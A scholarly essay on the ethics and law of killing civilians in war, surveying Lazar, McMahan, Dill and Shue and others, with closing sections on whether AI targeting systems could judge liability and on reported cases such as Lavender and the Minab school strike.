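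Tramel (2017), reviewing the book, says that Lazar offers several reasons for sparing civilians and expects at least one to apply in almost every situation. One is necessity, since attacks on civilians often achieve nothing. British and American bombing, for example, did not turn Germans against their government. But in the Second Boer War, the British wore down the guerrillas by victimising their families. Frowe (2018), in *Symposium on Seth Lazar's Sparing Civilians*, quotes Lazar's admission that necessity "protects civilians least when they need it most". He therefore needs other reasons that still apply when attacks on civilians work.

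Lazar measures a person's vulnerability to a threat by the harm she can expect from it, either overall or on the assumption that the threat occurs, and he thinks both measures matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that a village has a 10 per cent chance of being shelled and that shelling would kill half its people. Each villager has a 5 per cent chance of dying overall, but a 50 per cent chance if the village is shelled. Soldiers in a deep trench have a 90 per cent chance of being shelled, but shelling would kill only a tenth of them. Each soldier's chance of dying is higher than a villager's overall, at 9 per cent, but lower if they are shelled, at 10 per cent.

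Lazar thinks that people who cannot protect themselves lose control over whether they live, because that depends on their attackers or defenders. He counts this loss of control as a harm in addition to death. He also thinks we have duties to protect vulnerable people, so an attacker who kills them breaches those duties as well as violating their right to life. These duties help distinguish civilians from the soldier in Walzer's example, who is killed while taking a bath. The soldier may be as helpless as a civilian, but as Tramel puts the argument, an enemy has little or no duty to protect him and does have a duty to protect civilians.

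Tadros doubts that killing someone is worse because she is defenceless. He imagines two friends on a desert island, one of whom is an expert with an anti-aircraft gun. Terrorists have hijacked a plane and will kill everyone on board unless the pilot shoots one of the friends. Whichever friend he aims at, the expert will fire back, so both have the same chance of survival. Lazar's view implies that it is worse to shoot the friend who cannot use the gun, because she depends on the other to defend her. Tadros sees no difference, and points out that everyone in a complex society depends on other people and that we have no reason to regret this when those people are reliable.

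Tadros also argues that concern for individual vulnerability could favour bombing a city. Using invented figures again, a raid that kills 500 of a city's 500,000 people exposes each of them to a 0.1 per cent risk. A battle that kills 500 of 1,000 soldiers exposes each soldier to a 50 per cent risk. If it matters how an attacker spreads the risk, the raid looks better. Lazar has other reasons to condemn the raid, but he can't condemn it on grounds of vulnerability alone.

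The argument from risk concerns a different probability, the chance that the victim is innocent. In an article in *Ethics*, Lazar (2015) argues that killing an innocent person is worse if, when the killer acted, the victim was more likely to be innocent. Civilians are almost always more likely than soldiers to be innocent, so killing an innocent civilian is worse than killing an innocent soldier. In the earlier example of 100 soldiers and 1,000 civilians, under the high threshold, a randomly chosen civilian has a 95 per cent chance of not being liable, compared with 60 per cent for a soldier. Lazar can therefore treat the two groups differently even though he thinks many soldiers in both armies have kept their right to life.

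Tadros accepts a version of this argument but separates the risk that a victim is innocent from the risk that he will die. A sniper who murders someone cannot defend himself by saying that he was a bad shot and would probably have missed. He may have some defence if the evidence suggested that his victim was about to murder someone. The argument from risk therefore protects a civilian whose role is unknown, but it gives little protection to the minister, whose role in the war is public knowledge.

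The third reason concerns the attacker's intention. Lazar distinguishes opportunistic killing, such as bombing a town to frighten its government, from eliminative killing, in which the victim is only in the way. Killing soldiers who hold a hill is usually eliminative, because the attacker would have preferred to find the hill empty. Lazar thinks opportunistic killing is worse because it treats the victim as a tool. But this distinction does not always make killing civilians worse than killing soldiers. Tramel notes that killing people whom the enemy uses as human shields is also eliminative, because the attacker would be better off if they were not there.

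The philosopher Cheyney Ryan challenges the idea that frightening people into stopping a war always uses them as tools. In his example, which Frowe reports, Mafia bosses have ordered a violent turf war, and somebody harms them to make them call it off. Ryan calls this persuasive harming and doubts that it is much worse than eliminative harming. He extends the point to citizens whose support sustains a war. That extension seems hasty for a voter who has almost no influence and cannot call off the war. It is more plausible for the minister's colleagues, if they were directing the war and the defenders attacked them to make them end it.

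Lazar means his thesis to apply to both sides. Soldiers in an unjust war should not be killing anyone, but on his view they do less wrong if they spare civilians. Tadros thinks soldiers with evil aims often do worse by killing soldiers. When German soldiers killed Allied soldiers, they prolonged the war and shielded the people carrying out the Holocaust, whereas killing Allied civilians probably did little to help Germany. Tadros acknowledges that these wider effects do not count against Lazar's exact claim, which compares killings that affect the same number of people. But he adds that, even when the numbers are equal, soldiers on the just side have a strong right not to be killed as a means of stopping them from achieving a vital goal.

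Tadros would keep a narrower principle: for people with just aims, intentionally killing civilians is almost always harder to justify than intentionally killing soldiers. He allows that teaching everyone something closer to Lazar's version might be useful, since many people wrongly believe their own war is just.

Benbaji makes the opposite objection to Lazar, that his thesis protects civilians too weakly. In Frowe's example, defenders must take a hill to prevent a deadly attack. They can fight their way up and kill many enemy soldiers, or bomb a smaller number of civilians who are blocking another route. The law forbids the bombing however many soldiers would die in the fight. Under Lazar's thesis, each civilian death is worse than a soldier's, but how much worse is left open, so enough soldiers' deaths could justify the bombing. Benbaji thinks civilian immunity should not depend on numbers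 in this way.

Lazar's thesis gives the minister even less protection. As Frowe notes, Lazar does not claim that killing liable civilians is worse than killing liable soldiers. He sets liable civilians aside because he thinks there are very few of them. He thinks people become liable only by doing something significant, such as making a contribution without which the threat would not have arisen, and he says politicians can be liable. On his account, the duty to protect the vulnerable also covers only people who are not liable to the harm. A minister who pressed for the invasion and holds the government together could easily fall outside it, whereas Meisels would protect him even if he were the guiltiest person in the country.

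## Whether to obey the law of war where morality differs from it

Someone who thinks the minister has lost his right to life can still want the defenders to spare him, because the law that protects him also protects many innocent people. McMahan holds a similar view. It is fairly easy to show that the law should protect every civilian, but harder to show that the defenders must obey it when they know that this particular civilian is liable to attack.

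### Two kinds of divergence

Sometimes the law forbids what morality may permit, as with the strike on the minister. Lazar adds a more ordinary case from urban fighting. Civilians may endanger soldiers by revealing the soldiers' position or hiding information about a threat, without taking a direct part in hostilities. If some of these civilians are liable, soldiers may be morally permitted to attack them, or at least to take fewer risks to spare them. The law forbids the attack and requires soldiers to minimize incidental harm.

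The law also permits what morality may forbid. An invading soldier may lawfully kill the Polish volunteer, who on McMahan's view still has his right to life. Soldiers with a just cause can also kill lawfully but wrongly. Suppose both sides have agreed to a ceasefire at noon, and at ten to twelve a defending gunner shells a trench full of enemy conscripts. Killing the conscripts can no longer protect anyone, so on McMahan's account they are not liable to be killed. But they have not surrendered, so on the usual reading of the law they are still lawful targets. Dill and Shue, in *Limiting the Killing in War*, instead read the law as permitting only what military success requires. On their reading the shelling is unlawful, though they accept that the rules cannot in general restrict the killing of combatants.

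A person can satisfy both law and morality unless one requires what the other forbids. No one has to do everything the law permits, so an invading soldier who decides that his war is unjust can hold his fire without violating the law of war, though his own country may punish him for disobeying orders. The defenders can likewise spare the minister without doing anything wrong if morality permits the strike but does not require it.

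McMahan thinks that people who want to respect individual rights should refuse to fight in an unjust war, even though the law permits it. But he thinks they should nearly always obey the law's ban on killing civilians, even where morality differs from it, as they should the ban on killing prisoners.

### Why the law permits some wrongful killing

McMahan thinks the law has to let soldiers on both sides fight, even if invaders wrong the soldiers they kill. A law that permitted only the just side to fight would restrain nobody, because most soldiers trust their own government, distrust the enemy's and believe that their war is just. Those who have doubts usually fight anyway and claim that the cause is just. A law that forbade both sides to kill would be equally ineffective, and it would deny the victims of aggression their right of self-defence.

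Trials after the war would not solve the problem either. No court can say with authority which side was in the right, so most soldiers on the unjust side could plead that they had no way of knowing. Courts would then have to excuse them from severe punishment, and light punishments would deter few people.

The philosopher David Rodin thinks it is wrong to reduce the harm of war by giving soldiers a legal right to kill innocent people. Lazar reports his analogy of a society in which the majority kills one member of a despised ethnic minority each year as a sacrifice. When the authorities prevent the sacrifice, the minority suffers even more murders and other abuse that year. It would still be outrageous to legalise the sacrifice, even if fewer people would die.

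McMahan replies that legally permitting a form of murder is very different from committing one murder to prevent several others, because the lawmaker kills nobody and only creates conditions in which people will violate fewer rights. He admits that more needs to be said. His reply does not seem to distinguish war from the sacrifice, since the authorities who legalised the sacrifice would not kill anyone themselves either.

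Lazar finds better differences between the sacrifice and the law of war. Everyone knows in advance who the victims of the sacrifice will be, but nobody drafting the law of war knows which side will be unjust in the next war. Soldiers are also armed and have chosen a dangerous role. Lazar does not think that ignorance about the next war is a sufficient answer, since it offers nothing to people who enlist only to fight in just wars. He partly agrees with Rodin and thinks the law should neither grant nor deny soldiers a right to fight, but should still protect them from prosecution by the enemy for fighting. This would keep most of the practical benefits of equal treatment without declaring that the invader had a right to kill the volunteer.

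### Why the ban on attacking civilians has no exceptions

The law must let soldiers kill enemy soldiers because otherwise nobody could lawfully resist an invasion. There is no similar reason to let them kill civilians. McMahan concedes that a ban on killing civilians may sometimes deny the just side its best means of defence, but that side can still fight the enemy's army.

McMahan considers an exception to civilian immunity that would permit only the just side to attack liable civilians. Invaders who thought themselves just would use it too, and on his view every civilian they attacked would be innocent. The defenders would also misuse it, by attacking people who were not responsible enough to be liable or by killing too many innocent people along with the liable ones. An exception for both sides would be worse still, because it would give the invaders a legal right to make their attacks.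 McMahan thinks it is more important to deny the permission to the unjust side, and to stop the just side from abusing it, than to let the just side use it on the rare occasions when that would be right.

Suppose, for illustration, that the law allowed attacks on civilians who bore heavy responsibility for an unjust war, and that each side used this exception 100 times, killing one person each time. The just side is right in 40 cases and wrong in 60. The unjust side is wrong in all 100, because the people it attacks are not responsible for an unjust war. So 160 of the 200 attacks kill someone who is not liable. Even if the just side never made a mistake, half the attacks would still do so.

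These figures do not prove that the ban is right. If each of the 40 justified attacks saved five innocent people, they would save 200 lives in all, more than the 160 lost through misuse. The minister's death would save thousands. Someone who only counted lives could therefore favour the exception.

McMahan has several possible replies. Killing 160 innocent people is usually harder to justify than failing to save 200 others. The figures also leave out any further damage from the 160 wrongful attacks, some of which would kill bystanders or provoke retaliation. Invaders could use the exception to win an unjust war, if they killed the defending country's president and its resistance collapsed. Attackers are also likely to overestimate what a death will achieve, just as they overestimate how responsible their target is. These replies make a strong case for the ban, but they depend on predictions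 about people's behavior that nobody has the data to test.

McMahan compares the ban to a law that forbids everyone to own a gun. Such a law would sometimes leave an innocent person unable to defend herself. But if the authorities enforced it effectively, each innocent person would be safer than if some private citizens could have guns.

The comparison supports having the law more strongly than it supports obeying the law in an emergency. Suppose a woman lives under a sensible ban on guns, and a man breaks into her house to kill her. Her only defence is a pistol that a previous owner left in a drawer. Most people would think she may use it. The defenders could make the same argument for using their drone. The comparison also depends on effective enforcement, whereas an army that spares the enemy's civilians has no guarantee that the enemy will do the same.

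### Rules that do not depend on anyone's guilt

Dill and Shue think Walzer and McMahan are both wrong to derive the rules of war from the rights that individuals keep or lose. In their view, no workable set of rules could give each soldier what he is morally due. Wars are fights between collectives, and the harm they do is out of proportion to what most individuals did. A theory may sort soldiers into liable and not liable, but their injuries range from minor wounds to paralysis and a slow death. Dill and Shue ask what fault in deciding to join a war could make it appropriate for someone to come home a quadriplegic.

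Dill and Shue think the rules should limit killing as far as possible without making it impossible to win. Their model is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive projectiles. According to its preamble, the only legitimate object of states during war is "to weaken the military forces of the enemy". They read this as requiring armies to weaken the enemy's forces directly, by fighting them. Bombing a city to break its people's morale would weaken the army only indirectly, so they rule it out even if it would work.

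Their approach protects the minister without any argument about his innocence. His death would end the war because his government would lose its political support, but it would not weaken his army. They oppose the principle that an army may kill anyone whose death would bring victory sooner, which they think is no restraint at all. They cite the targeted killing of political leaders outside the military as a major current example of this reasoning.

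If the defenders follow this approach, they may have to kill thousands of conscripts to achieve what one missile could have achieved. Dill and Shue accept that their rules do not protect soldiers' rights, including those of soldiers who have done nothing to become liable to attack. They claim only that war can be limited in this way, and that rules based on liability cannot be applied consistently in battle.

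Shue had earlier gone further and argued that the morality of war consists entirely of the best rules for war. Lazar objects that a lawmaker can sensibly assume that people will fight unjust wars and write rules to limit the damage, but an invading soldier cannot treat his own fighting as inevitable, because he can stop. Shue admits that a soldier who realises he is killing unjustifiably should stop. In their joint article, Dill and Shue also deny that anyone who fights for an unjustified side is fully justified. They are mainly concerned with a soldier who has sincerely but wrongly concluded that his war is just, and they think he should follow the rules from then on.

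Their argument has less bearing on someone whose beliefs are correct. The defenders in the minister's case are right about their cause, the minister and what his death would achieve.

### When someone is sure that the case is exceptional

Whether such people may break a good law is a separate question from what the law should be and what morality would permit without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recent work has paid too little attention to what people should do, all things considered, when law and morality conflict.

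McMahan leaves the answer partly open. He says that killing certain civilians is sometimes morally permissible, but adds "or would be in the absence of the legal prohibition". This suggests that the ban might itself make the strike on the minister wrong. The ban could hardly restore the minister's right to life, which he lost through his own conduct. More plausibly, the strike would be wrong because each army that breaks the ban makes it easier for another army to ignore it, and some of that second army's victims will be innocent.

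McMahan gave a fuller answer in a 2008 essay, which Lazar summarises. His answer depends on whether morality requires, permits or forbids an act. This table sets out four combinations, with examples added.

| Moral status of the act | Legal status | What a soldier should follow, on McMahan's view | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Forbidden | The law | Killing the minister, if sparing him would also be morally acceptable |
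| Required | Forbidden | Morality | Killing the minister, if the defenders have a duty to save the people his war is killing |
| Forbidden | Permitted | Morality | Killing the Polish volunteer |
| Required | Permitted | Morality | Taking more risk than the law demands in order to spare conscripts |

The strike on the minister could belong in either of the first two rows, which give opposite answers. Lazar thinks this is a serious weakness. Soldiers have duties to protect their comrades and their country, and many have sworn oaths to do so. If they can save lives by killing liable civilians, they may be morally required to do it. Under McMahan's order of priority, they would then have to break the law. McMahan says that morality might "permit or even require" such killings, and it is hard to regard saving thousands of people as optional.

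He could reply that what morality requires depends partly on the damage to the ban. A duty to save lives often gives way when the only means of saving them would endanger many others. This reply is reasonable, but it requires the defenders to estimate the damage in each case, a judgement that a law without exceptions was supposed to make unnecessary.

Lazar also asks why a legal ban should outweigh a moral permission. He finds two arguments in McMahan. One is that soldiers should be reluctant to put their own judgement above the law, because the law is partly meant to spare them from making moral judgements when it is hard to think clearly. This draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that a law can give people a reason to stop weighing the other reasons for and against an act. Lazar objects that McMahan allows exceptions, and that to tell whether a case is exceptional, soldiers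 must consider the reasons the law was meant to let them ignore.

This objection would also rule out sensible reliance on rules elsewhere. A junior doctor can rely on her hospital's table of doses without working out each dose herself, and still stop if the table lists a hundred times the usual amount. A soldier could follow the ban in the same way. He would have to notice an obvious disaster, without having to reconsider the ban in every case. But the minister's case might itself look like an obvious exception, because so many lives depend on his death.

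A related argument for obedience, made by the legal scholar Adil Haque, is that soldiers will generally act more morally if they follow the law than if they follow their own judgement. In the invented example, commanders on the just side were right in only 40 of the 100 cases in which they used the exception. If they all felt sure, their confidence was a poor guide. A commander who also could not reliably tell which side was just would have to consider all 200 cases, in which only 20 per cent of the attacks were right. To trust his own judgement, he would need better evidence than the evidence that misled most of the others. In the example, the defenders are simply assumed to have such evidence.

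Haque's claim is much more persuasive for the law's prohibitions than for its permissions. The law does not forbid a soldier from fighting in an aggressive war, so he can follow it and still kill people who have done no wrong. A soldier who looks carefully at the evidence and therefore refuses to fight may do much better than the law requires.

Lazar points out that the argument also assumes few civilians are liable. If very slight responsibility were enough to make someone liable, soldiers might think that they could attack any adult on the unjust side and hit liable people often enough. McMahan can answer that killing most of those adults would achieve nothing, so they would not be liable. But then the case for obeying the law depends on a disputed theory of liability, and someone who rejected the theory would need another reason to obey.

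McMahan's other argument is that even a justified breach encourages unjustified ones. Lazar objects that this does not apply if nobody finds out about the breach, or if the enemy is too weak to retaliate. Lazar also objects that the argument implies soldiers are responsible for what other people later choose to do, although most revisionists think we are much more responsible for the wrongs we commit than for those we fail to prevent. Finally, the argument can require far too much of soldiers, since obeying a ban on attacking a liable civilian can get a soldier killed, whereas obeying a speed limit only delays a driver by a few minutes.

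The objection about secrecy is weak in the minister's case. His colleagues would notice that he had died on a country road and would probably suspect a drone. They might then attack the defenders' own ministers, who are innocent on McMahan's view. The objection about the harm of obeying the rule is much stronger, because those harmed include the civilians his army is shelling, who never agreed to die for the sake of the rule.

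Lazar adds that the argument would work just as well without the law, because soldiers would have to give up justified attacks that encouraged wrongful ones even if no treaty forbade them. McMahan could accept this. The treaty would still matter, because armies already share the rule it states, and an attack is more likely to encourage wrongful ones when it breaks a shared rule.

Philosophers have proposed other grounds for a duty to obey the law, but Lazar doubts that they work between enemies at war. One is fair play, the principle that people who benefit from others' restraint should show the same restraint. But enemies in a war are not engaged in a just common project, and one of them may do better by abandoning the rules. Another is consent, but not all soldiers promise to obey only lawful orders, and Lazar doubts that the promise binds those who made it once the enemy breaks the rules.

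His broader complaint is that an appeal to law does not answer the objection that McMahan's theory is too permissive. He compares it to a utilitarian's defence that slavery would never in fact produce the most happiness. Even if that were true, people's freedom should not depend on such a calculation, and civilians who are safe only because a law is useful might want a better guarantee. The complaint is convincing when applied to a voter or a shopkeeper, but less so when applied to the minister, who knowingly helped to start the killing.

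### The danger of saying so

If soldiers came to believe that some civilians have no moral right to life, they might obey the law less. Waldron (2018) urges the utmost caution for this reason in *Deep Morality and the Laws of War*. He points out that soldiers must be able to apply the laws of war amid fear, confusion and violence, so the laws need technical elements that are hard to understand in philosophical terms. He also argues that the laws are not robust, and that criticism may weaken them without putting anything effective in their place. He thinks it is easy to exaggerate how far they are "merely" conventional.

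McMahan accepts much of this. He expects good results if soldiers learn that the moral equality of combatants is only a convention, because they would think harder before joining a dubious war. A government that feared mass refusals might also be less willing to start such a war. But he thinks it would probably do more harm than good if people recognised that the absolute ban on killing civilians is a concession to human weakness.

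This puts him in an awkward position, because he is publishing an idea that may be true but that he thinks most people would be better off without. He hopes to keep soldiers obedient without hiding the idea, by telling them that both sides benefit from the bans in the long run and that morality supports them in nearly every case. Meisels avoids this problem by denying that law and morality diverge much here.

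Waldron's warning is a good reason for armies to teach the ban on attacking civilians without listing theoretical exceptions. It is a weaker reason for philosophers to stop discussing those exceptions, because a bad argument for civilian immunity may also lead soldiers to doubt the rule. For example, a recruit who learns that civilians are protected because they are harmless may start to doubt the rule when he meets one who isn't.

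### Supreme emergency

Walzer allows an exception to civilian immunity, which he calls supreme emergency, that does not depend on liability. As Dill and Shue describe it, a political community may attack civilians if it believes this is necessary to defend itself against a threat to its existence and expects the attacks to be effective and proportionate to the threat. Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities. He thinks it may have been defensible while Britain was fighting Nazi Germany almost alone, but not later in the war, when most of the bombing took place and Britain had other ways to fight.

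The dead in those cities included small children, who could not have been liable to attack. Killing them, like killing the minister's new driver, could be justified only as a lesser evil. McMahan's argument about the minister is based on liability, so it applies even when the nation's survival is not threatened. Anyone who thinks the minister still has his right to life could permit the strike only in the kind of emergency Walzer describes.

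Revisionists accept something similar to Walzer's exception. According to Lazar, nearly all of them think that only a rare and momentous catastrophe could justify intentionally violating someone's right to life. He would accept lesser-evil justifications more readily, because he thinks the alternative is contingent pacifism. But if killing innocent soldiers can be justified as a lesser evil in every just war, it is harder to deny that killing innocent civilians can be justified in the same way, so Lazar has to rely on his arguments that killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers.

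Dill and Shue reject supreme emergency as an exception to their rules. States at war routinely claim to be defending themselves, so an exception based on what a state believes would leave nothing of those rules. They say proposed exceptions are often "holes in the dike". Even with a reliable test of when a state was in such an emergency, the law would still have to specify what the state could do, because a permission to kill anyone whose death would help would set no limit.

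Dill and Shue would rather make sure that no state ever needs to attack civilians. Other countries can help a state under attack, and the UN Security Council can authorise them to do so. Dill and Shue argue that a Council member that vetoes the rescue shares responsibility for any civilians the desperate state then kills.

This is a sensible policy for other countries, but it leaves open what the desperate state should do if no help comes. Dill and Shue hold that a war is impermissible if it can be won only through terror tactics such as bombing cities. A people facing extermination might then have no permissible way to fight effectively. Dill and Shue do not claim that killing civilians is the worst of all evils, so they cannot simply say that it would be better for these people to die. Their argument supports keeping an exception for desperate states out of the law much more strongly than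 it supports the claim that nobody could ever be justified in breaking the law. A leader who broke it could admit this and face trial afterwards, which would probably damage the ban less than claiming a legal right to bomb a city.

### A court on the justice of wars

McMahan thinks the gap between law and morality should narrow over time. The law of self-defence gives more weight to the victim's safety than to the attacker's, and he thinks the law of war should ideally do the same. It cannot yet, mainly because it is hard for soldiers to find out whether their war is just. If that changed, the reasons for treating both sides alike would weaken.

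He proposes several improvements. Philosophers would first have to work out a better account of when going to war is just, since the classical writers discussed it briefly and mixed it with religious doctrine. Armies would then teach soldiers to make moral judgements about war, as they already teach them to fight. States would replace the short rules in the UN Charter with a more detailed law. An impartial international court would apply that law and announce which side was in the right, preferably during a war or even before it began.

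If this court became about as reliable as an ordinary criminal court, McMahan thinks states could make it illegal, and perhaps punishable, to fight in an unjust war. An invading soldier could no longer say he had no way of knowing that his war was unjust. McMahan admits that powerful states might still pressure the judges, and that the victors might want to punish whole armies regardless of what each soldier had done. He also admits that a soldier might face conflicting demands from the court, his country's law and his own conscience.

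Dill and Shue doubt that a court would change much under the present international order. The International Court of Justice would probably take several years to rule on a war. Even a faster court would have to compete for soldiers' trust with the schools, media and government of their country. Many soldiers would not believe the ruling. Others would believe it and fight anyway, because their state could punish them at once while the court was far away. Still, a ruling could help soldiers who already had doubts, and would make it harder for their government to claim that everyone agreed the war was just.

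Lazar raises another problem, which would remain even if every soldier accepted the court's rulings. A law that let the just side kill all its enemies would still permit it to kill some soldiers who were not liable. To follow liability exactly, the law would have to judge each soldier and each act separately. No treaty could do that, because its rules would either be impossibly complicated or amount to "kill only those who are liable", which gives soldiers no practical help.

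The court would therefore weaken civilian immunity less than it would weaken the legal equality of soldiers. Even if, in the invented example, the court completely prevented the unjust side from using the exception, the just side would still make its 100 attacks, and 60 of them would kill people who were not liable. To reduce that number to 10, the just side would have to be right about its targets in 90 attacks instead of 40. The court could confirm that the defenders' war was just, but the defenders would still need to know what each civilian had done and what killing him would achieve.

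## Whether an AI system could tell who is liable

In the minister's case, the defenders know by stipulation what he did and what his death would achieve. Real attackers have to find out, and armies increasingly use software to help them. AI can search more drone footage, phone records and intercepted messages than any staff of analysts could review. If it could also identify the few civilians who are liable to attack, soldiers' ignorance would be a weaker reason for the law to protect all civilians equally.

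### What a judgement of liability needs

To apply McMahan's criterion to a civilian, an attacker has to answer four questions.

| Question | What sensors and data can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the enemy's war unjust? | Who crossed the border first, where the troops are, what leaders have said | Whether the cause justifies killing, and whether peaceful means would have worked |
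| What did this person do and know? | Payments, messages, movements, job titles, votes in parliament | Whether he understood what his work was for, and whether someone had threatened him |
| What would the attack achieve? | What he contributes now, and who has similar skills | What his colleagues would do after his death |
| Who else would it harm? | How many people use a building, and when | Whether those people are themselves liable |

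Sensors help most with the last question. A drone can circle over a road until the minister's car is the only one on it. Even on this question, the law is easier to apply than McMahan's wide proportionality, because a system that followed McMahan would also have to judge whether the minister's driver and secretary were liable.

Determining what a person did and knew is much harder. Bank records might show that the banker paid an arms supplier last week, but not whether he knew what the supplier sold or whether an officer had threatened his daughter. His messages might help, but people lie, joke and leave things out, and someone under threat has good reason not to write about it. The system would also have to predict whether another bank would make the next payment if he died.

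The minister is easier to judge because he made his speeches and cast his votes in public. A language model could summarise them quickly, but so could a person who reads the newspapers. AI would add most in judging obscure people, whose responsibility is hardest to establish.

Developers would also have to choose a theory of liability before training the system. On Arneson's view, a civilian's hostile messages could count against him even if he had done nothing yet, while McMahan would treat them only as evidence of something he had done.

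### Whether the war is just

A mistake about the justice of the war would affect everyone on the list. If the enemy is fighting a just war, its civilians are not liable for supporting it, however accurately the system has recorded what they did. An army would probably build such a system on the assumption that the army's cause was just, since each side in a war usually believes that about its own cause.

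Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, examines two parts of the decision to use force that seem best suited to calculation: whether a war has a reasonable prospect of success, and how likely limited strikes are to escalate into open war. If AI gives poor advice on these, it is unlikely to give better independent advice on whether the cause is just.

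Renic accepts that people have a dismal record in decisions about war. Leaders overestimate their chances of winning and go to war out of revenge, fear or frustration. Experts can also be too pessimistic about the side that is in the right, as when many expected Russia to defeat Ukraine quickly in 2022. Software has no grievances of its own and can process far more information than a cabinet.

He doubts this would be enough. Training data can be biased, language models make things up, and it can be hard to find the source of an error in an opaque system. Success also means different things in different wars. For Ukraine, it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Morale and luck matter too, and nobody can measure them well. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as body counts and underestimated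 how long their enemies would keep fighting. A good system would have predicted NATO's military victory in Libya in 2011, but that forecast would not have covered the country's political disintegration afterwards.

Part of this objection can be answered, because a government can state its goal and ask for the chance of achieving it, and human advisers also have to guess at morale. Renic does not compare any system's forecasts with people's, so he does not show that AI would do worse. But a soldier could not judge whether his side deserves to win from even a better forecast of who will win, so Renic is more convincing when he argues that people have to decide what a just peace is and how much should be sacrificed for it.

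### The facts and the evidence

Even a very good system could only give an attacker evidence, and evidence can mislead him through no fault of his own. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two senses in which an act can be permissible. An act is permissible in the fact-relative sense if it would be permissible given all the relevant facts, whether or not anyone knows them. It is permissible in the evidence-relative sense if it would be permissible assuming the facts were as the available evidence suggests.

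In *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, Chapa (2024) applies this distinction to military AI. He imagines a commander with two ways to achieve an objective that is worth ten noncombatant lives but not a hundred. The evidence suggests that plan A will kill ten noncombatants and plan B a hundred, so the commander chooses A. For reasons the commander could not have foreseen, A kills a hundred noncombatants, and B would have killed only ten. The commander chose the only plan that was permissible on the evidence, but it was impermissible on the facts.

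As Chapa explains, revisionists hold that a soldier's liability depends on the facts, even if he had good reason to think his war was just. The same reasoning applies to a civilian whom an AI system wrongly identifies as the army's banker. He keeps his right to life however strong the evidence against him looked. The strike wrongs him even if the officer who approved it may not be to blame.

Critics such as Shue object that a commander cannot act on facts he does not have. Chapa thinks armies can reduce the problem by improving what commanders know, so that more of the attacks that seem permissible are permissible. He wants systems whose workings users can understand, and he wants users trained in how those systems fail. He argues that a commander can use a laser-guided missile without understanding optics, but needs some understanding of neural networks to recognise when their output is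 likely to be wrong.

Chapa compares this with the history of bombing. In the Second World War, only about half of American bombs fell within 1,200 feet of the target. By the Vietnam War, laser guidance had reduced that distance to 25 feet. But even an accurate weapon depends on accurate intelligence. In 1998 American cruise missiles hit a site in Afghanistan where Osama bin Laden was supposed to be meeting other al-Qaeda leaders, but he was in another city.

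The training Chapa recommends would help officers notice an unreliable output, but not discover that the banker had acted under threat if nobody had collected evidence of it. Judging attackers only by their evidence is also dangerous, because an army could make more strikes seem permissible by looking less carefully. The evidence-relative standard therefore needs a duty to investigate, like the law's requirement to do everything feasible to verify a target.

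### When few people are liable

A system can be right about most people and still produce a list that is mostly mistakes. In an invented example, an army examines 10,000 civilians, of whom 100 are liable to attack, using a classifier that is right about 95 per cent of each group. It flags 95 of the liable people, but also 495 of the 9,900 who are not liable. Only 16 per cent of the 590 people flagged are liable.

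The table compares this result with three variations, also invented.

| 10,000 people examined | Liable people flagged | Others flagged | Share of those flagged who are liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians, 100 of them liable | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| The same civilians, with 99.95% of the others correctly cleared | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| The same civilians, with a second independent check that is also 95% accurate | About 90 | About 25 | 78% |
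| Soldiers, 9,500 of them liable | 9,025 | 25 | 99.7% |

The last row uses the same classifier as the first. It does much better with soldiers because almost all of them are liable on the low threshold in the earlier example. A test on enemy soldiers would therefore give a misleading idea of how the system would perform on civilians.

A human reviewer could provide the second check, but the calculation assumes that his mistakes are independent of the classifier's. If he looks at the same bank records and draws the same wrong conclusions, he will approve many of the classifier's mistakes.

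Testers would also find it very hard to show that a system correctly cleared 99.95 per cent of the people who were not liable. To be 95 per cent confident, they would need to run it on about 6,000 people known not to be liable without a single false alarm. No army has a list of such people, because no institution decides who is liable in McMahan's sense, and even the philosophers who think some civilians are liable disagree about which ones.

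An army could respond by flagging only the people with the highest scores. It would miss many liable civilians, but it might flag far fewer who are not liable. This is the most plausible way to use such a system, though the highest scores would probably go to people like the minister, whom the army already knows about.

### What systems in use have judged

Targeting systems in recent wars have been used to answer simpler questions than who is liable. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, on an Israeli system called Lavender. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said that a check of a sample had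 found errors in about 10 per cent of cases, and that they often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to make sure that the target was a man.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently.

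If the reported error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. A 20-second check that the target was male would have caught few of these errors. Even a perfect list of members would not establish who is liable. Membership of an armed group matters a great deal in law, and if the group's cause is unjust, it is some evidence of responsibility. But membership does not show what a person did, whether he had a choice, or what killing him would achieve. A civilian who knowingly financed the group might be much more responsible than one of its cooks, yet he would not belong on the list.

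On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. As of mid-October, the Pentagon had not released its report on the attack. Most of the public evidence about AI's part in the attack comes from a Bloomberg investigation that relied on unnamed officials.

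The site had once been part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as one. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that satellite images showed walls separating the school from the compound by about 2017, and a football field and bright paint a year later. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main database.

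The military prepared its targets with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the work that used to take hours. Officials said that some users relied on it too heavily and expected it to catch old or inconsistent intelligence. No one from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm had reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

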